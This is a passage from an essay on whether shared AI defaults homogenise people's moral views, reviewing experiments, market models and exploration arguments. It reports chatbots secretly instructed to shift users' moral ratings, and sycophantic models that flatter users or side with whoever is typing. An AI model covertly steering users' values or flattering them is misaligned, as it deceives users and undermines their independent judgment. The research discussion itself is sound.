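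Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten useful ones has a utilitarian leaning of 0.4 and a deontological leaning of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83.

Each model strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73, drops of about two fifths and one quarter, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. People saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers rather than changed their outlook.

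Lyu and colleagues' second experiment gives some evidence that models' influence extends beyond the dilemmas they discuss. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans, including a control group who had used no model, rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed, such as compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The deontological model made people lean more deontological, and people who leaned further that way were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian model had no such indirect effect. This evidence is weaker than the dilemma result because the researchers could randomly assign models but not leanings, and people with different leanings may also differ in other ways.

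*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, instead of dilemmas. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight such acts were, from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and the other four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

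People's ratings moved in the direction the chatbot had urged. Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the average rating of acts for which it had urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation, and was 6.81 at the follow-up. It had also urged 26 people to be stricter about some acts, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but neither change during that time was statistically significant, and ratings of the control acts also fell by 0.17.

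Another weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where very high and very low ratings tend to move anyway when people answer again. The control acts started near the middle, so they are a poor check on this drift, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence, but someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader.

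People might also give way to an AI as they do to a crowd. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, with 165 people in Russia and 18 moral dilemmas. Apart from a control group, participants heard answers from six actors posing as fellow participants, from an AI that gave only its choice, or from an AI that added a sentence or two of justification. The supposed AI was a set of recordings, and on 12 of the dilemmas the answers deliberately went against what most people think. The AI that gave reasons swayed participants about as much as the actors did, and clearly more than the AI that gave none. With about 40 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons.

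Participants answered aloud and then filled in a private form. In the group with actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with under 3% in the group whose AI gave reasons. People apparently agreed with the actors in public while keeping their own view, but believed what they said after hearing the AI. Venerina and colleagues did not follow up with participants, so it is unknown whether that belief lasted even a day. The importance of reasons is the more useful result here, because the reasons given by models from different companies seem to be more alike than their verdicts.

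### Assistants with no instructions to persuade

In all these experiments on belief, researchers either built the bias into the model, told it to persuade, or wrote its answers themselves. The results show roughly how far a model can move people's moral views if someone wants it to. A default doesn't push users in this way. An assistant that habitually mentions safety first will usually mention the garden and the neighbours too, and will help with whatever the user decides.

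*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports how far GPT-4o moved people's opinions with and without an instructed stance. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK to rate, on an 11-point scale, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own thoughts. When the researchers told the model to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points towards that view relative to the control group. When they told it to hold that feminism had gone too far, opinions moved 0.38 points towards "too far". When they gave it no stance, opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". On this topic, the model's default had about two fifths of the effect of an instruction to hold the same view.

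The model also argued less well against its default. When assigned the view that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed, compared with 83% when it took the opposite side. This may be partly because good arguments for the assigned view are scarcer. Users didn't notice much difference and rated the model as equally persuasive on either side. In 98% of the conversations where it was assigned no stance, the model also flattered people or avoided challenging them. Flattery made people feel that the model agreed with them but wasn't detectably linked to whether their opinions changed, so someone can feel supported while their opinion shifts.

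Earlier experiments on politics found similar effects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) reports that voters who discussed an issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards that model's measured position, an effect at least as large as that of professional campaign advertising. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), the models leaned towards Joe Biden, and conversations with them reduced support for Trump among some of his supporters, even though the models had no instructions to influence anyone.

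*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) is the broadest test of nearly unmodified assistants. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which were prompted only lightly to act as discussion partners. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals on subjects such as tax, voting, energy and chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, the views of those who discussed policy changed by an average of 0.94 points on questions about American politics and 1.30 on questions about AI. Some of that change comes from people answering differently the second time, but views also moved significantly compared with those of the travel group.

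About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views, far more than admitted to any influence in the autocomplete experiments. People may recognise influence more easily in a discussion than when autocomplete suggests how to finish their sentences.

All six models had similar effects, even though users found GPT-5 less convincing and less enjoyable than most of the others. Models with shared defaults would produce this result, but so would six competent discussion partners who passed on the same facts. The changes in users' views also resembled those in earlier deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced material and debated the same proposals with each other. Some of the models' influence may therefore have improved users' views.

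So ordinary defaults probably do move people a little, at least on political questions and for a few minutes afterwards. Applying this to Helen takes some guesswork. She has heard less argument about care homes than most people have about feminism, which might make her easier to move, but she also knows her mother, which might make her harder to move. She may also return to the same assistant many times. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that over repeated sessions, people came to see a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it. Someone who trusts an assistant more may give its framing more weight, though the study doesn't establish that people's opinions moved further.

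### What a small pull would do to a population

Suppose everyone's view on some question moves 10% of the way towards a common default:

*New view = 0.9 × old view + 0.1 × default*

The default is the same for everyone, so it shifts the average but adds nothing to the differences between people. Each of those differences shrinks to 0.9 of its former size. Variance depends on the squares of the differences, so it falls by 19% (0.9² = 0.81).

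A shared default shrinks minorities even if it matches the average view exactly and so favors neither side. If views follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of people start out more than two standard deviations from the average on one side. If the default moves everyone 10% of the way toward the average, only those who started more than 2.22 standard deviations out (2 ÷ 0.9) remain beyond two, and they make up 1.3% of people. In a country of 100 million adults, that minority falls from about 2.3 million to 1.3 million. Rarer views lose a larger share of their holders, and the group beyond three standard deviations shrinks by about two thirds.

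| Pull towards the default | Fall in variance | Share still beyond two standard deviations on one side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 4% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 19% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 44% | 0.4% |

An off-centre default reduces variance as much as a centred one, but it shrinks the minority farther from the default more than the nearer one. If the default is one standard deviation above the average and pulls users' views 10% of the way towards it, the minority at the top shrinks from 2.3% to 1.7% and the one at the bottom from 2.3% to 1.0%.

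The cutoff of two standard deviations is arbitrary, and someone who moves from 2.1 to 1.9 has barely changed their view. Everyone also keeps the same rank, from the most typical view to the most unusual. The loss is real only if something depends on crossing a threshold, such as whether people feel strongly enough about a view to speak up for it or live by it.

The calculation also assumes that everyone moves the same proportion of the way towards the default, so the people furthest from it move the most. But those people might dismiss a model they disagree with so much. If people more than one and a half standard deviations from an average default ignored it, and everyone else moved 10% towards it, variance would fall by only about 9%, and the minorities beyond two standard deviations would not shrink at all.

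Frantzi and colleagues' results support the assumption of a proportional pull. When the model had no assigned stance, each extra point of initial disagreement with its leaning added 0.12 points to the shift, as a pull of about 12% would produce. When the model had instructions to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, the figure was 0.25. Part of this effect may arise because people who already fully agreed had no room to move further, but the results were much the same when the researchers left out extreme opinions. When the model argued that feminism had gone too far, initial disagreement made no significant difference to the shift. Frantzi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model with opposing values sometimes pushed people further away. A proportional pull therefore seems possible for a default that users find congenial, but it doesn't hold in every case, and a straight-line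 estimate can't show whether the few people who disagree most stop responding.

Measurements of the spread of views give less support to the idea of convergence. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of people's views rose after they talked with a model about policy, by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on those about AI. The rise was not quite significant when compared with the group who had talked about travel. In the earlier deliberative polls, the standard deviation had fallen by 0.13 and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed. That gap did not narrow after conversations with the models.

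Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may flatter people into holding their existing views more firmly. Frantzi and colleagues found no link between flattery and opinion change, which counts somewhat against this, though the finding comes from one topic.

Another possibility is that a common pull was there but other changes hid it. Suppose views start with a standard deviation of 3 points. A 10% pull alone would reduce it to 2.7. But people also react to a conversation in their own ways, and if these reactions are unrelated to their starting views and have a standard deviation of 1.5, the final spread is

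*√(2.7² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.1*

The average person's view would then change by about 1.2 points, which is close to what Hewitt and colleagues observed. A rise in spread therefore doesn't rule out a pull, though this doesn't show that there was one. If individual reactions regularly offset the pull, the shared default won't make minority views rarer in the way the table suggests, and the case for a monoculture would have to rest on people sharing reasons rather than positions.

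A small pilot study provides some hopeful evidence that consulting an AI can broaden the reasons people consider. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, Choi (2026) asked 29 people what a company should do about a product defect that it had not fully disclosed. People who had to consult an AI mentioned an average of 2.3 kinds of perspective, such as legal or technical, compared with 0.87 among those who could not use AI and those who were free to choose. Nearly everyone favoured telling the customers, regardless of group, and the number of counterarguments did not differ significantly. Only nine people had to use AI, and Choi recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

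Even if a larger experiment confirms the result, there could still be a monoculture, because Choi counted how many perspectives each person mentioned, not how much those perspectives overlapped between people. Ten people thinking alone might come up with one consideration each, six of them distinct. If an assistant gives all ten people the same three considerations, each person considers more, but the group considers only three instead of six.

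## Whether differences among users offset a shared default

Ruth, Owen and Helen asked the same question about their mothers and got three different recommendations, because each brought a different conviction to it. People who aren't worried about shared defaults expect this to happen everywhere. Users have their own aims, and they can tell an assistant how to behave, in one request or in standing instructions for every conversation. If they dislike one product, they can switch to another. They also talk to sisters, priests and colleagues, some of whom will say the assistant was wrong, and they ignore a good deal of the advice they get. On this view, a slight common slant should disappear among a billion people who disagree about so much else.

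Users differ in what they tell a model, and those differences probably have some effect. But a shared default applies to the points users don't mention, so variety in what they do mention may not change it.

### What people specify and what they leave open

Some of the clearest evidence on which differences among users survive comes from programming. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants try to make the best predictions from a dataset. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, so they include work from before and after AI assistants arrived.

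Many of these programs use random numbers, and programmers often set a "seed", a starting value that makes the same random numbers come out every time. Nearly any seed will do. Programmers already liked 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and about 42% of the programs with a seed used it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By May 2026, 91.9% did. The share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT, and it rose by about 1.2 a month afterwards. (Burtch gives the later rate as 0.92, but in his regression that figure is the increase on top of the earlier rate.)

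Burtch then compared the programs within each competition by their literal text, such as the names of variables, and by their approach. To compare approaches, Burtch used software that places programs close together if they do similar things, even if the code is written differently. After ChatGPT's release, the text became steadily more alike, but the similarity of approaches did not change significantly. Variable names and routine steps such as loading and plotting data converged most. Burtch found no convergence in the calls to machine-learning algorithms, which are the central part of an entry.

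His explanation is that programmers told the assistant which algorithm they wanted and left the details to it, so the algorithms stayed diverse while the details converged on common defaults. This is a natural inference from the pattern, but he didn't see anyone's prompts. In competitions where more of the code seemed to come from AI, approaches were also slightly more similar, though the effect was about half as large as it was for the text. This hints that approaches may converge too, but a second measure of variety in approach showed no such link.

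If moral questions work the same way, Ruth's sense of duty and Owen's respect for his mother's choices are like the algorithm and will survive, while the points that all three users left open are like the seed. Each user supplied a principle but didn't say how much it weighs against other principles, who else has a claim, which options exist, or what would change their mind. People seem to ask for advice this way, though this is a guess from one invented case rather than a count of real requests.

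Moral points, however, are not like the seed, which programmers leave open because they know it hardly matters. People may leave a moral point open because it seems too obvious to mention, because it is painful, or because it has never occurred to them. Burtch himself expects more convergence where people delegate more. A developer who wants a bug fixed and doesn't care how may leave the whole method to the assistant, and so may anyone who thinks the model knows better. Kaggle also rewards entrants for doing something different. The undecided voter has no method and gets no prize for originality, and so is a much better candidate for convergence than a Kaggle contestant.

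People can't directly specify a consideration they haven't thought of. If Helen has never noticed how much her mother depends on the woman next door, she can't tell the assistant to take it into account. She can usefully ask what she is missing, but she will get the model's default list, and other people who ask will probably get much the same one. She would do better to name another viewpoint and ask what a hospice nurse or her grandmother's priest would want to know. The role-play experiment suggests that models can mostly act on a value they are given. Steerability, meaning how far a model's answers change when a user tells it which values to apply, may therefore be less of an obstacle than knowing which viewpoint to ask for.

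Even considerations that users have thought of take effort to write down. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) includes a theorem on how this effort affects variety. If everyone uses the AI, its output varies less than users' preferences do, and variety falls further as preferences take more effort to communicate. If people can also do the task without AI, variety falls at first as the effort rises, then recovers when the most unusual users stop using the AI. When the effort is very high, everyone either does the task themselves or accepts the default. Ruth, for example, might ring her sister because explaining her parish to the assistant would take longer. That would preserve some variety, but only because she had stopped using the assistant.

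Differences in how users word the same request also seem to add little variety. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, tested six small language models on the word game Scattergories, in which players name something in a category, such as a fish, that starts with a given letter. He gave each model 11 prompts at three levels of randomness. Some prompts asked for creative answers that nobody else would think of. The models' rankings of possible answers changed much less between prompts than between models. Given only the differences between rankings, a standard clustering program correctly grouped all 198 combinations of model, prompt and randomness level by model. These models are now old, and Raghavan accepts that detailed prompts or personal information could change the answers more. Ruth's message does contain personal information, but most of it is about duty.

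### How much a billion opinions are worth

Suppose, then, that each user's view is mostly their own and the default supplies only a little of it. If the default is mistaken, that small influence can still do harm in a large crowd, because the shared mistake remains after individual mistakes cancel out.

Some moral questions, such as how much risk an old person should be free to run, may have answers that lie on a scale. If each person's view misses the right answer by an independent error with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the average view of *n* people has an error variance of 1/*n*, so the average is more accurate for larger crowds.

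Now suppose that everyone's view becomes 90% their own and 10% the default, and that the default's error also has a variance of 1. In the average of a billion users, the personal errors shrink to almost nothing, but the shared error contributes a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, however many users there are. That average is therefore only as accurate as the average of 100 independent people, which also has an error variance of 1/100.

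More generally, let *w* be the weight of the default, *N* the number of users, *k* the number of equally popular defaults, and *r* the correlation between the defaults' errors. Then

*Equivalent number of independent people = 1 ÷ [(1 − w)² ÷ N + w² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k]*

Five independent defaults raise the number from 100 to 500. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the number rises only to about 109, so the four extra assistants add the equivalent of about nine people. The table gives the results for a billion users.

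| Weight of the default | One default | Five defaults, correlation 0.9 | Five independent defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,500 | 2,717 | 12,500 |
| 5% | 400 | 435 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 109 | 500 |
| 25% | 16 | 17 | 80 |

It is generous to assume that the assistants are equally popular. If seven assistants had independent defaults and the American market shares that Comscore measured in June 2026, with the five smaller ones splitting the last fifth of the market evenly, they would be worth 287 people at a weight of 10%, instead of the 700 that equal shares would give.

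If half of all users ignore the default and the rest give it a weight of 10%, its average weight is 5% and the crowd is worth 400 people. Only the average weight matters in the formula, so the crowd would again be worth 100 people if one user in ten copied the default exactly and everyone else ignored it. Opposite reactions to the default do cancel out. If it draws 60% of people a tenth of the way towards it and pushes 40% away by the same proportion, the average weight is only 2% and the crowd is worth 2,500 people.

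Different assumptions could change these numbers a great deal. For example, the default may be wiser than the average person. If its typical error is half as large as a person's, a crowd that gives it 10% weight is as accurate as 400 independent people instead of 100. Taking some advice also makes each user more accurate, even if the default is no wiser than they are. The error variance of a single user's view falls from 1 to 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²) because the user's error and the default's are independent and partly cancel. Each user therefore gains by giving the default a little weight, even though the average of all their views becomes less accurate. This resembles the result about two firms that both adopt a better algorithm, but it doesn't depend on scarcity.

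The least realistic assumption is that people's errors start out independent. People who grew up in the same society share many mistakes. Suppose the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1. Without AI, the average of a billion people is then about as accurate as the average of 10 people with independent errors. Adding a default with a weight of 10% and an unrelated error raises that number slightly, to 11, because the default dilutes the mistakes people already shared. If the default repeats those mistakes exactly, the number falls to about 7. Models learn from what people write, so they probably repeat many of our common errors, but nobody knows how many. By this calculation, a shared default is much more worrying if people's errors are fairly independent, or if the default reinforces a mistake that is already widespread.

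It also matters whether anyone relies on the average. Elections and social norms roughly average people's moral opinions, though nobody computes the mean for all of humanity. Burtch offers a parallel from Kaggle programming competitions. In competitions where the entries were more alike, scores fell further between the public scoreboard and the final one, which uses data that gave entrants no feedback. He notes that this is only an association, but a shared blind spot would produce the same pattern.

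Arguing alone doesn't remove the shared part. If Ruth and Owen argue and each moves halfway towards the other, the average of their views stays the same, including whatever both took from the assistant. A good reason can shift that average, but somebody has to think of it. Owen can challenge what Ruth says about duty, but neither is likely to challenge an assumption about professional carers that both absorbed without noticing. A friend with an unusual view might challenge it, if the default hasn't already made such friends rarer.

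### Assistants that adapt to each user

An assistant could in principle learn each user's values and fill Ruth's and Owen's gaps accordingly. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a way to respect different ethical beliefs without putting one worldview above the rest.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) gives a mathematical model of when differences among users could preserve variety. In the model, each writer has a preferred style but also adapts to an assistant. Let *λ* be the weight a writer gives the assistant's style. If everyone uses the same assistant, the differences between writers eventually shrink to 1 − *λ* of the differences between their preferred styles. Retraining the shared assistant on everyone's writing changes the style they converge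 towards, but not this fraction.

If each writer has a personal assistant that keeps learning, the fraction becomes

*(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − ρλ)*

where *ρ* (rho) is the share of new training that comes from the writer's own text instead of everyone's. With *λ* at 0.5, a shared assistant preserves half the difference between two writers. A personal assistant preserves three quarters of it if *ρ* is two thirds, and all of it if *ρ* is 1. The reason is that the assistant also moves towards its writer, so adapting to it costs the writer less individuality. In simulations with 100 writers, a measure of diversity was 0.057 when the assistants learned only from the whole population, and 0.171 when each learned only from its own writer.

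Thejaswi and colleagues studied style and make no claim about ideas or values. The same mathematics could apply to values, but only where each user has a preferred position for the assistant to learn. Ruth has a position on duty in general but none on whether her brother owes as much as she does, so on that question the assistant can learn only from what she writes after reading its earlier answers. It might then mistake its own default for her opinion and repeat it to her with more confidence.

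Personalisation has other limits too. Kirk and colleagues point out that people far from a product's defaults may have to do the most work to adapt it. They also don't assume that a personalised model gives people what they would endorse on reflection, particularly if it infers their preferences from behaviour. In their scheme, the law rules out some uses, each company sets further limits, and users choose freely within what remains. One company might allow far-left and far-right assistants while another permits only centrist ones, so companies would still decide how much variety is possible even with personalised assistants.

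If the assistant has to guess a user's values, it may guess a stereotype. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an experiment in which models given personas with unexpected combinations of traits could fall back on stereotypes instead of expressing the personas' intended views. A model that knows Ruth goes to church might give her a typical churchgoer's opinion of care homes. That would replace one default for everyone with one for each type of person. By the averaging calculation, this would still be an improvement, provided the defaults made different mistakes.

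A more immediate problem is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them. Early chatbots already did this. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, presented five of them with opinions on subjects such as feminism and abortion, and on average the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. Memory now seems to make the problem worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems deferred to users' misconceptions more than models that reread the earlier conversation. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes about the user. Those tests used questions with correct answers, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes a 2026 study of real users by Jain and colleagues, in which models often agreed more when they could draw on a longer conversation or a profile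 of the user.

Sycophancy extends to moral disputes. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested whether models judge a user's behaviour more gently when they know the user has been sad. On disputes from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, this knowledge raised Gemini's sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points. The models often avoided disagreement by not judging the behaviour, rather than by openly taking the user's side.

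An assistant that agrees with each user could protect variety. If it agrees with Ruth about duty and with Owen about independence, both keep their views, and their individual mistakes cancel out when many people's opinions are averaged. But neither hears an objection, so each loses a chance to become more accurate. Averaging also does much less for Owen's mother if Owen is wrong.

Sycophancy is itself a shared default. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a test for four habits: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side it is. To check for the last habit, researchers present the same conflict from each party's point of view. A model fails if it tells both parties that they did nothing wrong.

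Such a model consistently favours whoever is typing, even though it has no consistent view of the conflict. In the care-home conversations, that is always the child. If assistants everywhere lean a little towards the person asking, their errors in these families will all favour the child and so won't cancel out. The mother could consult an assistant herself and be told that she is right, but an 84-year-old who leaves the gas on may be less likely to do so than her daughter. And where the user offers no framing to accept, the model can still fall back on the common default.

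### Whether competition makes assistants differ

The remaining hope is that companies will offer different defaults because customers want them. This hope draws on an objection MacAskill and Davidson raise against their own view, that markets and users' instructions may leave AI character with little effect. For example, if an AI adviser helped an AI company decide how to divide its computing power between safety research and improving its models, the objection implies that the leaders' priorities and the market would affect the decision far more than the adviser would.

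MacAskill and Davidson reply that both constraints are loose. The example of the undecided voter shows how much instructions can leave open, and markets also leave companies room to choose. Companies with very different cultures can all succeed. At a crucial time there may be only one leading company, or events may move too fast for competition to correct choices that slightly reduce profit. Competition also has little effect on behaviour in rare situations, such as constitutional crises. And customers' expectations can change, as public attitudes to nuclear power and the pesticide DDT did.

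These replies show that developers have real choices, as MacAskill and Davidson argue, but not whether those choices will be alike. A company that wanted to put an old person's friendships before her safety could probably do so without losing many customers, but for the same reason it wouldn't gain many. One part of the objection suggests that the choices will be more alike, because competition may push every leading company towards the same narrow range of characters that are maximally helpful and perhaps sycophantic.

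Raghavan makes the best case that markets reward difference. In his model, people use generative AI to produce things for sale, and they earn less when a competitor makes the same thing. Suppose two producers can each make one of two products, worth 3 and 2, and they split the value if they make the same one. A producer with no competitor would always make the first. But if both always did so, each would earn 1.5, and either could earn 2 by switching to the second.

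The producers reach a balance when each makes the first product with probability 4/5. Each then expects 1.8 from either product, since 3 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.8 and 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8, so neither has a reason to change. The total value produced would be highest, averaging 3.8, if each made the first product with probability 3/5. It averages 3.6 at the balance and 3 if both always make the first product. Competition therefore creates variety, but less than would maximize total value, because a producer who chooses the popular product ignores the competitor's loss. Raghavan proved that more competitors produce more variety and that, in his model, selfish choices always achieve at least half the best possible total.

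He also found that a weaker model can win customers by being different. In Scattergories, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when it played alone, against 68% for Phi-3.5. But Phi-3.5 did better when more players competed for distinct answers, because it had a larger stock of valid ones. This gives some reason to hope that companies will fill the gaps ChatGPT leaves.

But this offset depends on users being worse off when they get the same output as everyone else. Raghavan's counterexample is teachers who use AI to write homework. Teachers have no reason to vary a problem set that is just as useful when a school across town uses it too, unless other teachers start to publish solutions online. Moral advice is like homework whose solutions haven't been published. Helen loses nothing if a million other families hear the same advice, so she won't pay for an assistant that says something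 else. Products for people with firm convictions, such as the imaginary JosephAI, are a partial exception. They could do well because their customers know what they want, but they would compete only over convictions that customers can name.

Even people who value being different may conform too much. Thejaswi and colleagues show this in a model where writers choose how far to adopt the assistant's style. Each writer weighs the reward for sounding standard against attachment to their own style and the pleasure of standing out, but ignores how their conformity makes other writers stand out less. If the reward is three times as strong as each of the other two motives, writers give the assistant's style a weight of two thirds, although one half would be best for them as a group. Something similar could apply to moral views. If Ruth keeps an unusual opinion about family duty, she bears the awkwardness,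 but some of the benefit goes to people who can compare their own opinion with hers.

Two recent experiments tested models in situations where they did worse if they made the same choice. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each chose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the first day, the most common first choice was the same company for every vendor's model, and it attracted up to 76% of requests. That company may have been a good bargain, but it couldn't serve every agent.

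Choices then spread out, because the favourite ran out of lorries and raised its prices. Showing agents how much capacity each company had left reduced the concentration by a third. Dividing the agents among the three vendors' models had no clearly detectable effect. Moral views don't become scarce or expensive when they are popular, so these market pressures don't spread them out.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models can give different answers when rewarded for doing so. The study asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a disease. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others knew they would be rewarded only if their answer differed from another participant's. The table shows how often two answers matched.

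| Who answered | Any valid answer | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentive, often with written reasoning that correctly favored an obscure answer, but they tended to pick the same obscure answer. Using different models greatly reduced matches, which supports the view that a choice of products matters, but answers still matched twice as often as people's did. Giving the models personas based on real participants' age, sex, job, ethnicity and education didn't reduce matches between different models any further. This is evidence against the idea that a user's background alone will make answers diverse.

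The models gave similar answers even though they could produce alternatives. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, answers from different models matched only 3% of the time. The models varied their answers much less when left to find their own method.

Naming a city is very different from advising a daughter, and these models date from 2025 or earlier. But the experiment gave the models a clear reason to differ, which an assistant answering Helen doesn't have.

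## Whether a shared default makes moral errors last longer

A slant in AI models that a billion users fail to cancel out does lasting harm only if it is mistaken and people are slow to find out. Before AI, some of societies' moral mistakes faded after people tried living differently. The fifth premise is that fewer people try this when AI models share a default.

Hedden and Raghavan think this may be the most compelling objection to algorithmic monoculture. Their argument concerns exploration, which means trying options that don't currently look best to learn whether they are better than they look.

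### How a better option gets buried

In their model, people arrive one after another and choose between two options, each with a fixed probability of success that nobody knows. Everyone starts with the results of a few early trials of both, picks whichever has the better record so far, and learns only how that option turned out. Computer scientists call this greedy. Most people buy cars this way, choosing the one that seems best rather than one that is probably worse so that later buyers can learn from it.

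Suppose the better option succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 50%, and each has been tried once. The probability that the better option failed and the worse one succeeded is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In that case, the better option's average is zero, while the worse option's average will always stay above zero because it has already succeeded once. If everyone chooses the option with the higher average, nobody tries the better option again.

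In a monoculture, everyone sees all the earlier results. In a polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. If five groups each run their own early trials, the chance that all five abandon the better option at the outset is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. That is about one in 3,000, compared with one in five for a single group. (The full risks are somewhat higher, because an unlucky run later on can also bury the better option.)

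Hedden and Raghavan proved more generally that, if enough people choose, a monoculture is more likely than a polyculture to leave a record that fails to show which option is better. The proof relies on each group eventually settling on one option and no longer switching. If different groups settle on different options, people keep trying both, and someone who pools the records will see which is better. If every group settles on the better option, the pooled record also favours it. In the long run, the pooled record can therefore mislead only if every group settles on the worse option. If one group does this with probability *p*, then *k* groups all do it with probability *pᵏ*, which is smaller. In simulations of 1,000 choices, more groups meant fewer failures, however much early experience people started with.

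However, the groups in the theorem share their early trials, which limits how much separating them can help. If the five groups in the example had all relied on one unlucky trial, they would all have abandoned the better option. Separate companies that train their models on much the same text may be in a similar position.

The theorem also concerns what an onlooker with every record could work out, not how many people choose well. In the example, each group has a 20% chance of abandoning the better option at the outset, so on average a fifth of people do so under either system. With five groups, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets stuck this way. Separate groups help because someone can compare them, but only if others act on the comparison.

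### When nothing forces people to try alternatives

In morality, an option is a practice or view whose merits people learn partly by living by it. Suppose the first stories families heard about keeping a frail parent at home described unusually bad outcomes. Assistants learn from these stories and advise moving the parent into a care home early. Helen follows this advice, so nobody finds out how her mother would have managed at home for another two years, with the gas cut off and a neighbour looking in. If the move goes reasonably well, it adds to the evidence in favour of care homes, but people learn nothing new about keeping a parent at home.

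In hiring, scarcity partly protects against lasting errors, because most firms end up trying candidates who looked less promising. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds, separate judgments still did better than an ordinary shared one, although pooling the firms' information did at least as well as keeping judgments separate. Any number of people can hold the same moral view, so the objection to a shared default is stronger there. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when everyone is free to choose any option, their theorem gives a strong reason to prefer polyculture.

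Feedback between people and models could slow moral change further. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a loop in which institutions influence users, users influence AI, and AI influences institutions, so a delay in one spreads to the others. In the model, values were more likely to become locked in when a few members of the network had very many connections.

How long the delay lasts depends on how often companies update their models. Suppose experience and argument move a society's view 10% of the remaining distance towards a better one each year, while assistants pull it 5% of the way towards their default. If the default never changes from the old view, the society stops two thirds of the way to the better one. But if companies retrain their models every year to match the previous year's opinion, the society covers half the distance in about seven years, which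 is about as long as it would take without AI.

Companies often replace their models, so a complete halt seems unlikely. But the calculation assumes that experience and argument remain fully effective. The exploration argument gives a reason to doubt this, because people who all live the same way learn little about other ways of living. Chatbots' tendency to favour existing policies could also keep their defaults more than a year behind.

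### Whether a few dissenters are enough

Some people will ignore the default, and a few of them may explore enough for everyone. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gives this idea some mathematical support. The paper studies "optimists", who judge each option by the highest success rate that is plausible given its record. Optimists try neglected options because a high success rate is still plausible when the record is short.

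The paper's upper limit on the total loss from bad choices has two parts. One grows with the population but shrinks very quickly as the optimists become more optimistic. The other doesn't grow with the population but is inversely proportional to the share of optimists, so it is ten times as large when they make up 1% of the population as when they make up 10%. A small minority of optimists can therefore prevent most of the losses in a very large population if they are optimistic enough, but pessimists provide no such benefit.

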